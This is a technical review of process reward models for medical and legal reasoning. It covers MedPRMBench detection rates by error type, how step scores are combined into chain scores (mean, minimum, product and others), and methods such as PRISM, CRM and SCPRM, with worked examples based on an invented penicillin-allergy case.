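*MedPRMBench* is the most detailed test of whether reward models can find medical errors. It has 6,500 test questions, each with one sound reasoning chain and one with inserted errors, and 113,910 labelled steps in total. The faulty chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

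Its main measure, PRMScore, is built from F1 scores. For wrong steps, recall is the share of wrong steps that the model flags, precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

PRMScore is the average of this F1 and the corresponding one for correct steps. A model that approves everything gets 38.5%.

| Model | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
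|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on *MedPRMBench* | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0% |

Zheng and colleagues produced the trained model by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 6,870 other questions. GPT-5.4 did best among 20 models that were only instructed to check each step, though newer models now exist. The reasoning model QwQ-32B catches the most wrong steps in the table, but only because it rejects nearly every step. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, would miss almost any critical error.

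The trained model has an advantage because its training and test errors come from the same process, and these errors may differ from the mistakes that language models make on their own. The model caught 81% of wrong steps in chains based on expert-written reasoning but only 69% in chains based on model-written reasoning, which is what it would have to judge in practice. Reward models trained on mathematics do far worse in medicine. Of those that Zheng and colleagues could test reliably, the best caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps.

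The trained model rarely raised false alarms, flagging at least one step in 2.0% of the error-free chains. A smaller version with 4 billion parameters caught more of the wrong steps (83.0%) but raised false alarms in 6.0% of the error-free chains. Their PRMScores are almost the same, 86.6% and 86.4%, so the overall score is of little use in choosing between them. The smaller model may be the better choice for best-of-N selection in medicine, since rejecting a sound chain only requires another attempt.

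The results by type of error are more worrying.

| Type of error | Steps caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 97.5% |
| Dismissal of valid alternatives | 96.8% |
| Reliance on an irrelevant detail | 95.5% |
| Redundant step | 94.6% |
| Invented information | 86.4% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 84.9% |
| Wrong order of causes or events | 73.6% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| Claim without sound evidence | 67.2% |
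| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The model catches nearly all redundant steps, such as an unnecessary scan, but only slightly more than half of missing prerequisites, such as prescribing without checking the allergy history. A missing check, unlike a wrong dose, leaves no text to mark down. The model also misses about a third of claims without sound evidence, such as recommending amoxicillin for a patient with a documented allergy.

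More training examples of an error help a model catch it. Zheng and colleagues compared a model trained without any examples of missed safety checks with one trained on a similar set of the same size that included them. Including them raised the detection rate for missed safety checks by 20.2 points but PRMScore by only 0.57, so a developer watching the overall score would hardly have noticed the improvement. For missing prerequisites, the detection rate rose by 7.4 points and PRMScore did not change. Including either kind of example also slightly increased false alarms.

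### Finding errors and choosing answers

A model that is good at finding errors isn't necessarily good at choosing a chain. Zheng and colleagues had three small language models write 64 chains for each question in two medical exam datasets, and scored each chain by its lowest step score. Returning the highest-scoring chain was less accurate than majority voting, which returns the most common answer, in five of the six combinations of model and exam. The largest drop was from 75.8% to 70.1%, for a medical model called Meerkat on the MedQA exam.

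Weighting the votes by the scores gave higher accuracy than plain voting in all six combinations, but the gains were at most 1.1 points and only one was statistically significant.

Yun and colleagues got the opposite result with the same Meerkat model and the same exam. Majority voting reached 76.0% accuracy, and returning the chain that Med-PRM scored highest out of 64 raised this to 80.0%. Med-PRM is therefore far better than the other reward model at picking exam answers, even though it does far worse on *MedPRMBench* (56.1% against 86.6%). Med-PRM learned from chains that language models wrote without inserted errors, and from a judge that knew the right answer. This training probably helps it pick exam answers but prepares it poorly for noticing that a safety check has been deleted.

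The exams grade only the final answer, so neither result shows which model would choose safer prescriptions. Still, a high PRMScore doesn't guarantee that a reward model is fit for best-of-N selection. When the selection takes the highest-scoring of 64 chains, a few wrong chains with very high scores are enough to make it select a wrong one.

### Why wrong steps get high scores

Careful labels alone don't prevent overcrediting. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal and colleagues also blame the usual training method, which treats each step separately. The model gives a step the score *r*, the label *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and training minimises the cross-entropy

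−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)].

If the model can't tell right steps from wrong ones, the best it can do is give every step a score equal to the share of correct steps in the data. With PRM800K, a wrong step that the model doesn't understand will therefore tend to score around 0.73, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. Fluent wrong steps are especially likely to score high, because they resemble the correct steps that make up most of the training data.

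Their remedy, called PRISM, trains on pairs. Each pair consists of a correct and a wrong next step for the same partial chain, with scores *r*⁺ and *r*⁻, and training minimises

−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so the model can't do well by giving everything a high score. The training starts with pairs that are easy to tell apart and moves on to harder ones.

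PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more without new human labels, the researchers take a later step from the same chain and treat it as a wrong next step. For example, if the step gives an equation's final root before simplifying, it counts as wrong even if the root is correct. This increases the number of pairs to about 220,000.

The idea could suit medicine well. If a sound chain checks the allergy record and then prescribes a drug, the prescription would become a wrong next step at the point where the check belongs. That error is a missing prerequisite, the type that the *MedPRMBench* model catches least often. On PRMBench, a mathematics benchmark with a similar category, PRISM raised the score for prerequisites from 57.7 to 62.4. But Agrawal and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, and the order of steps is less strict in medicine. For example, a doctor may rightly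 start treating a dangerous infection before the test results arrive.

Overall, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the model accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Training on the extra data with the usual method only cut it to 67.0%, so the pairs matter. But PRISM also raised the share of correct steps that the model rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Results on ProcessBench were mixed. After the last round of training, F1 had risen from 81.8 to 82.4 on the easiest set of problems and fallen from 66.7 to 64.8 on a set of olympiad problems.

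Even after this improvement, the model accepts nearly half of the wrong steps. Training on differences also has a drawback for safety. If a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong one 0.80, the order is right, and Agrawal and colleagues regard this as mostly a success. But a system that blocks any chain with a step below 0.5 would let the wrong step through. Best-of-N selection has a related problem because it compares chains with different beginnings, whereas the members of each training pair share the same beginning.

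### What a better formula cannot repair

*OC-PRM*, a closely related paper by the same authors (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues), also argues that accepting unsound chains limits how well best-of-N selection can perform, while rejecting sound ones mainly slows it down. This contrast is clearest when a reward model makes only one of the two mistakes, but most make both.

As before, *p* is the share of chains that are sound and α the share of unsound chains that pass. If the reward model also fails a share β of the sound chains, the ceiling becomes

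*p*(1 − *β*) / (*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)α).

If α is 0, the ceiling is 100% regardless of β, as long as some sound chains pass. If α is above 0, rejecting more sound chains (a higher β) also lowers the ceiling, because sound chains then make up a smaller share of those that pass. Reducing α is still the priority, but an increase in β can offset some of the gain. If half the chains were sound and PRISM's error rates for steps applied to whole chains, the ceiling would rise from 58% to 65%. It would have reached 67% if the model had not also become more likely to reject sound chains.

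With graded scores, the outcome can be worse than this ceiling. If the most overcredited chains score higher than any sound one, generating more chains makes best-of-N selection more likely to pick an overcredited one, so accuracy could fall as N grows.

No aggregation rule can separate an unsafe chain from a safe one if both have the same step scores. Suppose a missed safety check is the only wrong step in a chain, and the reward model flags such steps 68.8% of the time, as the one trained on *MedPRMBench* does. Even a rule that rejects every chain with a flagged step would accept about three in ten of these chains.

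## Combining step scores into one score for the chain

Even when the reward model gives the critical error a low score, the aggregation rule decides whether the dangerous chain still wins.

Take a variant of the pneumonia chain, again for the patient with documented anaphylaxis to penicillin. It diagnoses pneumonia, names the likely bacterium, prescribes amoxicillin, gives the usual dose and arranges a follow-up visit. The reward model scores these steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95, so it has noticed the error. A plainer chain prescribes a safe drug from another class but explains itself less well, and scores 0.75 on all five steps. (These numbers are invented too.)

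### Six rules applied to the same two chains

For a chain of *n* steps with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the common rules give the following results.

| Rule | Formula | Amoxicillin chain | Plain chain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ | 3.90 | 3.75 | Amoxicillin |
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* | 0.78 | 0.75 | Amoxicillin |
| Last step | *s*ₙ | 0.95 | 0.75 | Amoxicillin |
| Product | *s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ | 0.081 | 0.237 | Plain |
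| Geometric mean | (*s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 0.61 | 0.75 | Plain |
| Minimum | lowest of *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ | 0.10 | 0.75 | Plain |

Each rule makes an assumption about how errors combine. The sum counts every step separately, so any step that scores above zero raises the total. One more harmless step at 0.95 would lift the amoxicillin chain from 3.90 to 4.85. The mean removes this direct reward for length, but it assumes that an error does damage in proportion to its share of the chain. This is a poor way to judge a prescription, because a single error can harm the patient even if every other step is correct.

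Recalculating the mean after each step shows the compensation. The mean rises from 0.67 after the amoxicillin step to 0.74 after the dose and 0.78 after the follow-up visit, while the minimum stays at 0.10. This matters in a guided search, where the program has to score unfinished chains. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show for reinforcement learning in general that a program can update a score one step at a time under the sum, mean, minimum and several other rules. In their small example with three possible paths, different rules favour different paths although the rewards are the same.

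The last-step rule assumes that the final step's score reflects all the earlier steps. This can be reasonable when the reward model estimates the chance that the chain will reach the right answer. The rule fails if the model scores each step separately. For example, a chain that chooses the wrong drug could still score well if its last step recommends a follow-up visit, which is sensible whichever drug the patient takes.

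The product of the step scores is exactly the probability that the whole chain is right only if each score is the probability that its step is right, given that all earlier steps are right. Some reward models learn such conditional scores. Multiplying ordinary scores assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

The minimum doesn't require errors to be independent, because a chain can never be more likely to be entirely right than its least certain step. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the amoxicillin chain has at most a 10% chance of being sound. But the minimum is only an upper limit and can be far too high. For the plain chain it gives 75%, although the probability would be 24% if errors were independent.

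### How a long chain dilutes an error

Suppose one step scores 0.10 and all the others score 0.95. The mean is then

0.95 − 0.85/*n*,

which rises with every routine step. It passes 0.90 once the chain has more than 17 steps, so a system that accepts only chains with a mean above 0.90 would accept this one.

| Steps in the chain | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
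| 5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

When the dangerous chain has three or four steps, the mean ranks it below a plain chain that scores 0.75 on every step. From five steps on, the mean ranks the dangerous chain higher. The geometric mean does so only from ten steps on, which is about the length of the faulty chains in *MedPRMBench*.

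The product fails at the same point, though this is less obvious because its values are so small. If both chains have ten steps, the dangerous one scores 0.063 and the plain one 0.056. The error lowers the dangerous chain's score by a factor of 7.5 relative to the plain chain's (0.10 against 0.75), but each of the other nine steps raises it by a factor of about 1.27 (0.95 against 0.75), which together more than offsets the error. The product is therefore still compensatory, though much stricter than the mean. Only a step score of exactly zero would rule out compensation, and reward models rarely give one. The minimum is the only one of the six rules under which good steps can never make up for a bad one.

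Even a zero can be diluted under a geometric mean if the formula includes a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, use such a formula in a system for mathematics problems with images. The language model lists the visual facts that its steps rely on, such as the radius of a cylinder, and the system checks each one against facts extracted from the image. It then combines the results into a reliability score,

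*r* = [(*p*₁ + ε) × … × (*p*ₘ + ε)]^(1/*m*),

where *p* is the support for each of the *m* facts, from 0 to 1, and ε is one millionth. Wang and colleagues intend *r* to drop sharply if any one fact is clearly unsupported. With five facts it does. If one has no support and the other four have full support, *r* is 0.06. With 20 facts, however, one complete failure still leaves *r* at 0.50. A system that checked a prescription against a long patient record in this way could bury a single contradiction, such as the allergy.

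### What the stricter rules cost

Multiplying step scores penalises long chains. Two steps at 0.6 give 0.36, while twelve steps at 0.9 give 0.28, so a short chain of doubtful steps can score higher than a long, careful one. This is a safety problem in medicine, where a careful chain is often longer because it checks the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. Each sound check that scores 0.9 lowers the product by a tenth, and a chain that omits the checks avoids this loss. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that physicians identified in the NOHARM cases.

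The geometric mean corrects for length, giving 0.6 and 0.9 for these two chains, but it allows dilution. No adjustment of this kind avoids both problems, because anything that stops a long chain from losing points for its many good steps also lets those steps reduce the effect of a bad one.

The minimum has a different weakness, which is that a single false alarm ruins a sound chain. If the reward model wrongly flags a share *f* of sound steps, and the false alarms are independent, the share of sound *n*-step chains with at least one flag is

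1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At *f* = 5%, this is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. At 1%, it is 10% and 18%.

Assuming that false alarms are independent across steps is pessimistic here. The reward model trained on *MedPRMBench* wrongly rejected about 5% of correct steps but flagged only 2.0% of error-free chains, so most of its false alarms must have been in chains that also contained a real error. Correct chains can be rejected much more often when the problems are harder. On ProcessBench, the better of the two reward models in *SCAN* accepted 90.7% of fully correct solutions to grade-school problems, but only 47.8% of those to olympiad problems.

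Best-of-N selection can make up for false alarms even at this rate. If half of all chains are sound and the reward model wrongly flags 40% of those, there is still a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent chains is sound and unflagged. A system that checks a single answer would withhold 40% of its sound answers or send them to a person.

The minimum also ignores every step score except the lowest. A chain with nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.60 ranks below a chain with ten steps at 0.61, although every step in the second chain is doubtful. If the low scores are partly random, a developer can have the reward model score each step several times and average each step's scores before taking the minimum. This reduces the noise without letting a high score on one step offset a low score on another. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the reward model makes every time.

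### Right steps and entirely right chains

The same conflict arises when developers decide what a language model should learn to maximise. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, mainly studies how hard it is to tell from final results alone which early step of a long process went wrong, but one part of the paper compares two objectives for step-level feedback. Let *r* be 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, in chains of *H* steps. The objectives are

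J_add = E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_H], the expected number of right steps, and

J_mult = E[*r*₁ × … × *r*_H], the probability that every step is right.

If each of the *H* steps is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then J_add = *Hp* and J_mult = *p*^*H*. With 100 steps at 99% each, the expected number of right steps is 99, but the chance that the whole chain is right is about 37%. Emadi concludes that systems trained on the sum learn to produce chains that are mostly correct but still invalid.

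This example alone does not support that conclusion, because if *p* is the same for every step and the length is fixed, training that improves one objective also improves the other. The objectives can favour different models when errors are concentrated in particular steps. Suppose model A writes ten-step chains in which nine steps are always right and the prescription is right 10% of the time, while model B gets each step right 90% of the time. A has the higher expected number of right steps, 9.1 against 9.0, but only 10% of its chains are entirely right, compared with 35% of B's. Training on the sum would therefore favour A, which nearly always overlooks the allergy. The objectives can also disagree when chains differ in length, since extra steps can only raise the sum and lower the product.

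The 0.37 also depends on errors at different steps being independent. If one step in a hundred is wrong on average, the probability that a hundred-step chain is entirely right can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0 if every chain contains exactly one wrong step, and 0.99 if one chain in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest have no errors.

In Emadi's account, both objectives also depend on the assumption that one wrong step invalidates the chain. This holds for a mathematical proof, but a medical chain that orders an unnecessary scan has a wrong step and may still be safe to follow. For medicine or law, *r* should therefore be 0 only for a critical error, so the developer again needs the list of errors that must not be offset.

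Maximising J_mult directly is difficult, because its learning signal is weaker than that of J_add by a factor of *p*^(*H*−1). For 100 steps at 95% this factor is about 0.006, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. For ten steps it is 0.63, so the difficulty is much milder at the length of a typical medical chain. Emadi proposes to start with the sum and move gradually towards the product, using

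(1 − λ) J_add + λ J_mult,

with λ rising from 0 to 1 as the model improves. The formal result is about this schedule. It guarantees that the learning signal keeps at least a share *c* of its strength under J_add, as long as λ is no more than 1 − *c* and the two objectives don't pull the model in opposing directions. The last condition leaves out the cases where the conflict is sharpest. The mixture also remains partly compensatory until λ reaches 1. In the example above, it favours model B only once λ exceeds 0.29.

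Emadi also looked for the problem in 50 real chains on grade-school mathematics. Eight of them had at least 80% of their steps rated correct but ended in a wrong answer. In six of the eight, the automatic check rated every step correct because it checked the arithmetic and couldn't detect a misread question. Those six are cases of overcrediting, and multiplying the step ratings would also have given them full marks. Good steps outweighed an error in at most two of the 50 chains.

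### How the rules compare on real tests

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of aggregation rules. Its reward model, BiPRM, reads each chain forwards and backwards, so it can use later steps to judge earlier ones. The paper compares four rules in best-of-*N* selection on two mathematics tests, with *N* from 8 to 128, across 54 combinations of test, reward model, training method and answer-writing model.

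| Rule | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum | 45.88% |

The mean did 0.11 points better than the minimum, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues still used the minimum in their main experiments because a single error invalidates a proof.

Using the maximum step score lowered performance by only 1.6 points, even though this rule ignores every error as long as one step looks good. With the smallest reward model and one of the answer-writing models, it was the best of the four rules. Since such a rule does almost as well as the others on this test, the test provides little evidence about which rule is best at exposing a critical error.

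The short chains in the test help to explain this. They appear to average only about three steps, and in a three-step chain the mean hardly dilutes a low score. One step at 0.10 and two at 0.95 average 0.67, so the mean would also reject the amoxicillin chain.

Errors in mathematics also tend to spread. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a chain guesses the wrong formula for a sequence in step 2 and spends the rest of its five steps defending it. BiPRM scores the steps 1.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.17, and even the mean is only 0.37. In the amoxicillin chain the scores go straight back up to 0.95 after the error, which is the pattern that averaging hides. (A forward-only reward model gave every step of the sequence chain at least 0.99, so no rule would have caught the mistake from its scores.)

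The mean smooths out random errors in the scores, while the minimum can depend on a single score that is low by chance. Which method works better depends on how often a low score points to a real error. Suppose the reward model gives a low score to 75% of critical errors and also to some step in 5% of sound chains. If 30% of chains contain a critical error, 87% of the chains with a low score contain one. If only 1% do, the figure falls to 13%, and most of the chains the minimum discards are sound. The mean can then easily do better on a test that counts right answers.

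The mean is not necessarily the better rule for prescriptions, because such a test treats discarding a sound chain and accepting a dangerous one as equally bad. Even when only 13% of low scores mark real errors, rejecting those chains is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about seven times as much harm as discarding a sound chain.

*SCAN* compares using the minimum step score with using the last step's score in best-of-8 selection on four mathematics tests. With the better of its two reward models, 70.1% of the selected answers were correct using the minimum and 68.9% using the last step. With the weaker model, which was trained on less data, the figures were 69.1% and 69.3%. So the better rule differed between two models trained by the same method. Most of the minimum's advantage with the better model came from the hardest test, where it scored 47.7% and the last step 44.2%.

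One of the chains in *SCAN* closely resembles the invented example. A download restarts from the beginning, but the chain includes only the time needed for the rest of the file. The reward model scores the steps up to and including this mistake 0.96, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.03, which gives a mean of 0.71. In a correct solution to an olympiad problem, one sound but difficult step scored 0.67. The minimum clearly separates the false step from the difficult one, but the faulty chain's mean is higher than the difficult step's score.

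Wang and colleagues compared their geometric mean with four other rules on problems that combine images and text, again using best-of-8 selection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for answer-writing models with 8 and 26 billion parameters.

| Rule | 8 billion | 26 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 41.7 | 46.8 |
| Position of the first error | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Share of steps judged correct | 41.0 | 45.8 |
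| Bonus for runs of correct steps | 40.7 | 45.4 |
| Average with more weight on later steps | 39.5 | 44.0 |

The comparison did not include the plain minimum or product. The geometric mean did best, but it was only about one point ahead of the share of correct steps, the rule closest to an ordinary mean. The average that gives later steps more weight did worst, probably because misreadings of an image usually occur early in the chain, where this rule gives them the least weight.

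The runner-up would be a bad choice for law. It divides the position of the first wrong step by the number of steps, and gives 1 to a chain with no wrong step. The negligence chain's only wrong step is the last of four, where it advises the client to sue, so it also gets 1. This flaw is barely noticeable on tests of visual mathematics.

All three comparisons count only correct final answers, as do those by Lightman and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, so they don't measure how often each rule would let a dangerous prescription through.

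### Choosing a rule

The sum is a poor choice for ranking chains of different lengths, because it rewards padding. The last step's score is suitable only if it takes the whole chain into account. The choice among the other rules depends mainly on how long the chains are, how often the reward model flags sound steps, and how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a sound chain. The limits in the table are rough and follow from the worked examples, so a developer should recalculate them with the reward model's own scores.

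| Chain length | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Cost of a missed error | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 steps | Any rate | Low | Mean |
| 5 steps or more | About 5% or more | Low | Mean |
| 5 to 9 steps, all chains of similar length | About 1% | Moderate | Product |
| 5 to 9 steps, chains of different lengths | About 1% | Moderate | Geometric mean |
| 10 steps or more | About 1% | Moderate | Minimum |
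| Any length | About 1% | High | Minimum |
| Any length | About 5% or more | High | Minimum, with more candidate chains, repeated scoring of each step, or human review of rejected chains |

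## Reward models that carry an early error forward

Some reward models score each step on the condition that all earlier steps were right, as the product rule requires. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Chen and colleagues build on the same idea in SCPRM, their reward model for medical and legal questions. In both, an early error should keep the score low for the rest of the chain.

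### How CRM scores a chain

CRM treats a chain as a process that can go wrong once and then stays wrong. At each step *t*, the model estimates *h*(*t*), the chance that this step is the first to go wrong, given that all the earlier ones were right. The chance that the chain is still right after step *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

The chain score is *S*(*T*), the value after the last step. Each step's reward is the change it makes to the logarithm of *S*, which works out as

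reward for step *t* = log(1 − *h*(*t*)).

Here is the five-step amoxicillin chain again, with the earlier invented step scores as the values of 1 − *h*(*t*).

| Step | 1 − *h*(*t*) | *S*(*t*) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Names the likely bacterium | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Prescribes amoxicillin | 0.10 | 0.09 | −2.30 |
| Gives the usual dose | 0.95 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
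| Arranges a follow-up visit | 0.95 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

The rewards still add up to log *S*(*T*), but a perfect step earns 0 and every other step earns less, so a good step can never offset a bad one. The amoxicillin step lowers the total by as much as about 45 routine steps do. Adding up rewards therefore leads to compensation only when good steps earn positive rewards.

The training data give the outcome of each chain and, if the answer was wrong, the first wrong step. CRM learns from them through three losses. The first raises *S*(*T*) for chains that reach the right answer, and the second lowers it for chains that don't. The third raises *h* at the first wrong step and lowers it at the steps before.

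The third loss was essential. In best-of-N selection on MATH500, a 500-problem mathematics test, CRM picked a correct solution from 128 candidates 56.6% of the time. Without the third loss, its accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the 47.0% it reached with eight candidates. Using the third loss on a tenth of the available data raised the 128-candidate result to 47.6%. A developer who wants a reward model to carry an error forward therefore needs at least some labels that show where the error occurred.

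### What CRM gains, and what it counts as wrong

An ordinary step-level reward model that ranked chains by their lowest step score reached 54.6% on the same 128 candidates, two points below CRM. With eight candidates, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 54.2% against 53.0%. CRM's advantage was larger in guided search. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and 100 candidates, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH500, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary model.

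Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on the step rewards alone, without checking any final answers. The model trained with CRM solved 77.8% of MATH500, compared with 71.6% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. When they replaced CRM's reward with 1 − *h*(*t*), which is positive for every good step, the score fell to 71.4%.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. On multiple-choice health questions, choosing among 64 candidates, CRM picked the right answer 60.7% of the time and the ordinary reward model 57.1%. But PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a chain, did slightly better than CRM, at 61.4%.

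CRM's definition of a wrong state is a bigger problem for medicine. A chain enters a wrong state when it can no longer reach the correct answer. If an exam question asks only for the diagnosis, the amoxicillin chain never enters a wrong state, because its diagnosis of pneumonia is correct. The first loss would then push *S*(*T*) towards 1, training the model to approve the prescription.

The labels for CRM's main experiments come from sampled continuations, so they have the same weakness. A developer in medicine or law would have to redefine the wrong state as "the chain contains a critical error that no later step has corrected" and relabel the data. Otherwise the reward model carries forward only errors that change the answer.

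### How SCPRM scores a path

SCPRM applies the same product to paths through a knowledge graph, where each hop is one step of the reasoning chain. For example, a search for microRNAs connected with breast cancer might follow a path from the disease to a gene and then to a microRNA.

The score has two parts, which Chen and colleagues adapted from A\*, a classic method for finding the cheapest route through a network. A\* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. SCPRM does the same with rewards:

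path score after *k* steps = log(1 − *p*₁) + … + log(1 − *p*ₖ) + log *w*ₖ.

The paper calls *p* a "safety probability", but the formula uses 1 − *p* as the probability that a step is safe, so *p* is actually the probability that the step is unsafe. The sum over past steps is the cumulative reward, and it works the same way as CRM's.

The last term, log *w*, is the future reward, which reflects how far the path still is from what the question asks for. A language model first turns the question into a schema, such as disease → gene → microRNA, and a person reviews the result. During training, the target for *w* is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between numerical representations of the question's schema and the path's sequence of entity types. A path that matches the schema has a target of 1. Chen and colleagues added this term partly because a plain product penalises long paths, and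 many questions need several hops.

SCPRM trains on pairs of paths, one sound and one flawed, and learns to score the sound path higher by a margin, both at the end and at the first wrong step of the flawed path. Training never compares *p* itself with a label, so a *p* of 0.05 needn't mean a 5% risk. The values are useful for ranking paths, but a developer who wants to block every path above a certain risk would have to calibrate them first.

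To answer a question, a tree search uses the scores to explore the graph. Starting from the entity in the question, it repeatedly picks a promising path, extends it by one hop and scores the result. It also uses that score to update the earlier points on the path, so that later rounds favour branches that have scored well. A bonus for rarely visited branches keeps the search from settling on one branch too soon. When the search budget runs out, the end points of the highest-scoring paths become the answers.

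### SCPRM's results on microRNAs and criminal law

The main test measures pairwise accuracy, or how often a reward model scores the sound path in a pair above the flawed one. Chen and colleagues used their own questions on microRNAs and Chinese criminal law, along with ComplexWebQuestions, an existing set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the results in per cent for models with 8 billion parameters.

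| Reward model | Medicine | Law | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPRM | 95.3 | 88.1 | 81.9 |
| Ordinary step-level model | 91.8 | 86.7 | 80.2 |
| CRM | 91.5 | 87.0 | 79.6 |
| SCPRM without the future reward | 89.7 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
| SCPRM without the cumulative reward | 84.2 | 78.3 | 70.1 |

SCPRM came first in all three subjects, and also with two smaller language models. Its lead in medicine is fairly clear. In law, it led the ordinary model by 1.4 points, which is less than one standard deviation across training runs (1.5 points for SCPRM and 2.1 for the ordinary model).

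A second test measured whether the tree search found correct answers. A medical or legal question counted as solved if any of the top three answers was correct, and a general question only if the first answer was correct. SCPRM solved 85.0% of the medical questions, 82.3% of the legal ones and 73.3% of the general ones. The best prompted baselines, which used GPT-4o-mini without training on these graphs, solved 83.1%, 81.3% and 72.8%. SCPRM's average gain was 1.18 points, and the standard deviations of its results ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 points.

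Both parts of the score contributed to these answers. In medicine, removing the cumulative reward cut the share of solved questions to 72.9%, and removing the future reward cut it to 78.3%. In law, removing the future reward had the larger effect, cutting the share to 69.7%, compared with 72.6% when the cumulative reward was removed.

### Whether SCPRM removes compensation

Chen and colleagues describe SCPRM as non-compensatory and say that it effectively vetoes risky paths. Their own results give several reasons to doubt this.

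CRM's score is a product that no later step can raise, so CRM should have beaten the ordinary reward model if compensation was the main problem. Across three subjects and three model sizes, it lost eight of nine comparisons. The exception was law with the largest model, where it led by 0.3 points. The penalty on long paths may explain some of these losses.

The ablation suggests the same thing. Without the future reward, SCPRM has only the cumulative part, which carries errors forward, and it did worse than the ordinary model in all three subjects. Removing a part can hurt for other reasons, such as settings that suited the full system. Still, SCPRM's lead over the ordinary model depends on the future reward, which plays no part in carrying risk forward.

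The future reward can even bring compensation back. Suppose a path has three steps that are safe with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, and it ends close to the question's schema, with *w* = 0.9. Another path has three steps at 0.95 but is still far from the schema, with *w* = 0.25. Without the logarithms, their scores are

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.244 and

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.214,

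so the risky path wins. A path's score can also recover after a risky step, because SCPRM recalculates *w* at every hop. If the risky step comes second and *w* is 0.3 at that point, the score is 0.086. One more safe hop that brings *w* to 0.9 lifts it to 0.244. This is risk compensation even in the narrower sense of the paper's abstract.

Such cases are easy to imagine because the schema records only entity types. For example, a path from breast cancer through an irrelevant gene to a microRNA has the right types, so it can get a high *w*. One remedy is to use the future reward only to rank paths whose cumulative reward is already acceptable.

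The test pairs can't settle the question either. In the medical and legal pairs, the flawed path doesn't follow the logic of the question. In the general pairs, the researchers created the flawed path by replacing entities or relations at random. Neither method isolates a chain with one critical error among otherwise good steps, which is the case compensation concerns. The share of solved questions is even weaker evidence, because it depends only on the final answer.

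The future reward might be more valuable in medicine for catching omissions. A developer could write a schema for prescribing, such as diagnosis → allergies and other drugs → choice of drug → dose. A chain that skips the second stage would be far from the schema, even if none of its sentences is false. The distance would have to be a separate check, since otherwise good steps could outweigh it. Nobody seems to have tested this on written medical reasoning.

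### When a chain corrects its own mistake

A lasting penalty also lowers the score of a chain that proposes amoxicillin and then switches to a safe drug. If the first proposal keeps the score near zero, best-of-N selection may discard good advice, and training may discourage the model from checking its work.

The drawback is smaller in a knowledge graph than in written reasoning, where a mistake remains in the text. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) describes a model that follows the path 1 → 2 → 4 → 5, finds that entity 5 leads nowhere, and returns to entity 4 to choose another. The final path omits the bad hop, so the hop does not lower that path's score.

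CRM only partly solves this. It doesn't count a mistake as a wrong state if the chain later corrects it, and the first loss rewards every chain that ends in the right answer. But the model has to score the amoxicillin step before the correction appears. If it sets *h* to 0.90 there, no later step can bring *S* above 0.10. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* is stricter, because it labels every partial chain that contains an error as wrong, even if a later step corrects it.

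In practice, CRM didn't discourage reflection. During reinforcement learning with its rewards, expressions such as "wait" and "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy on MATH500 rose. This measure also counts "however" and "alternatively", so the increase shows more reconsideration but not necessarily more corrected errors.

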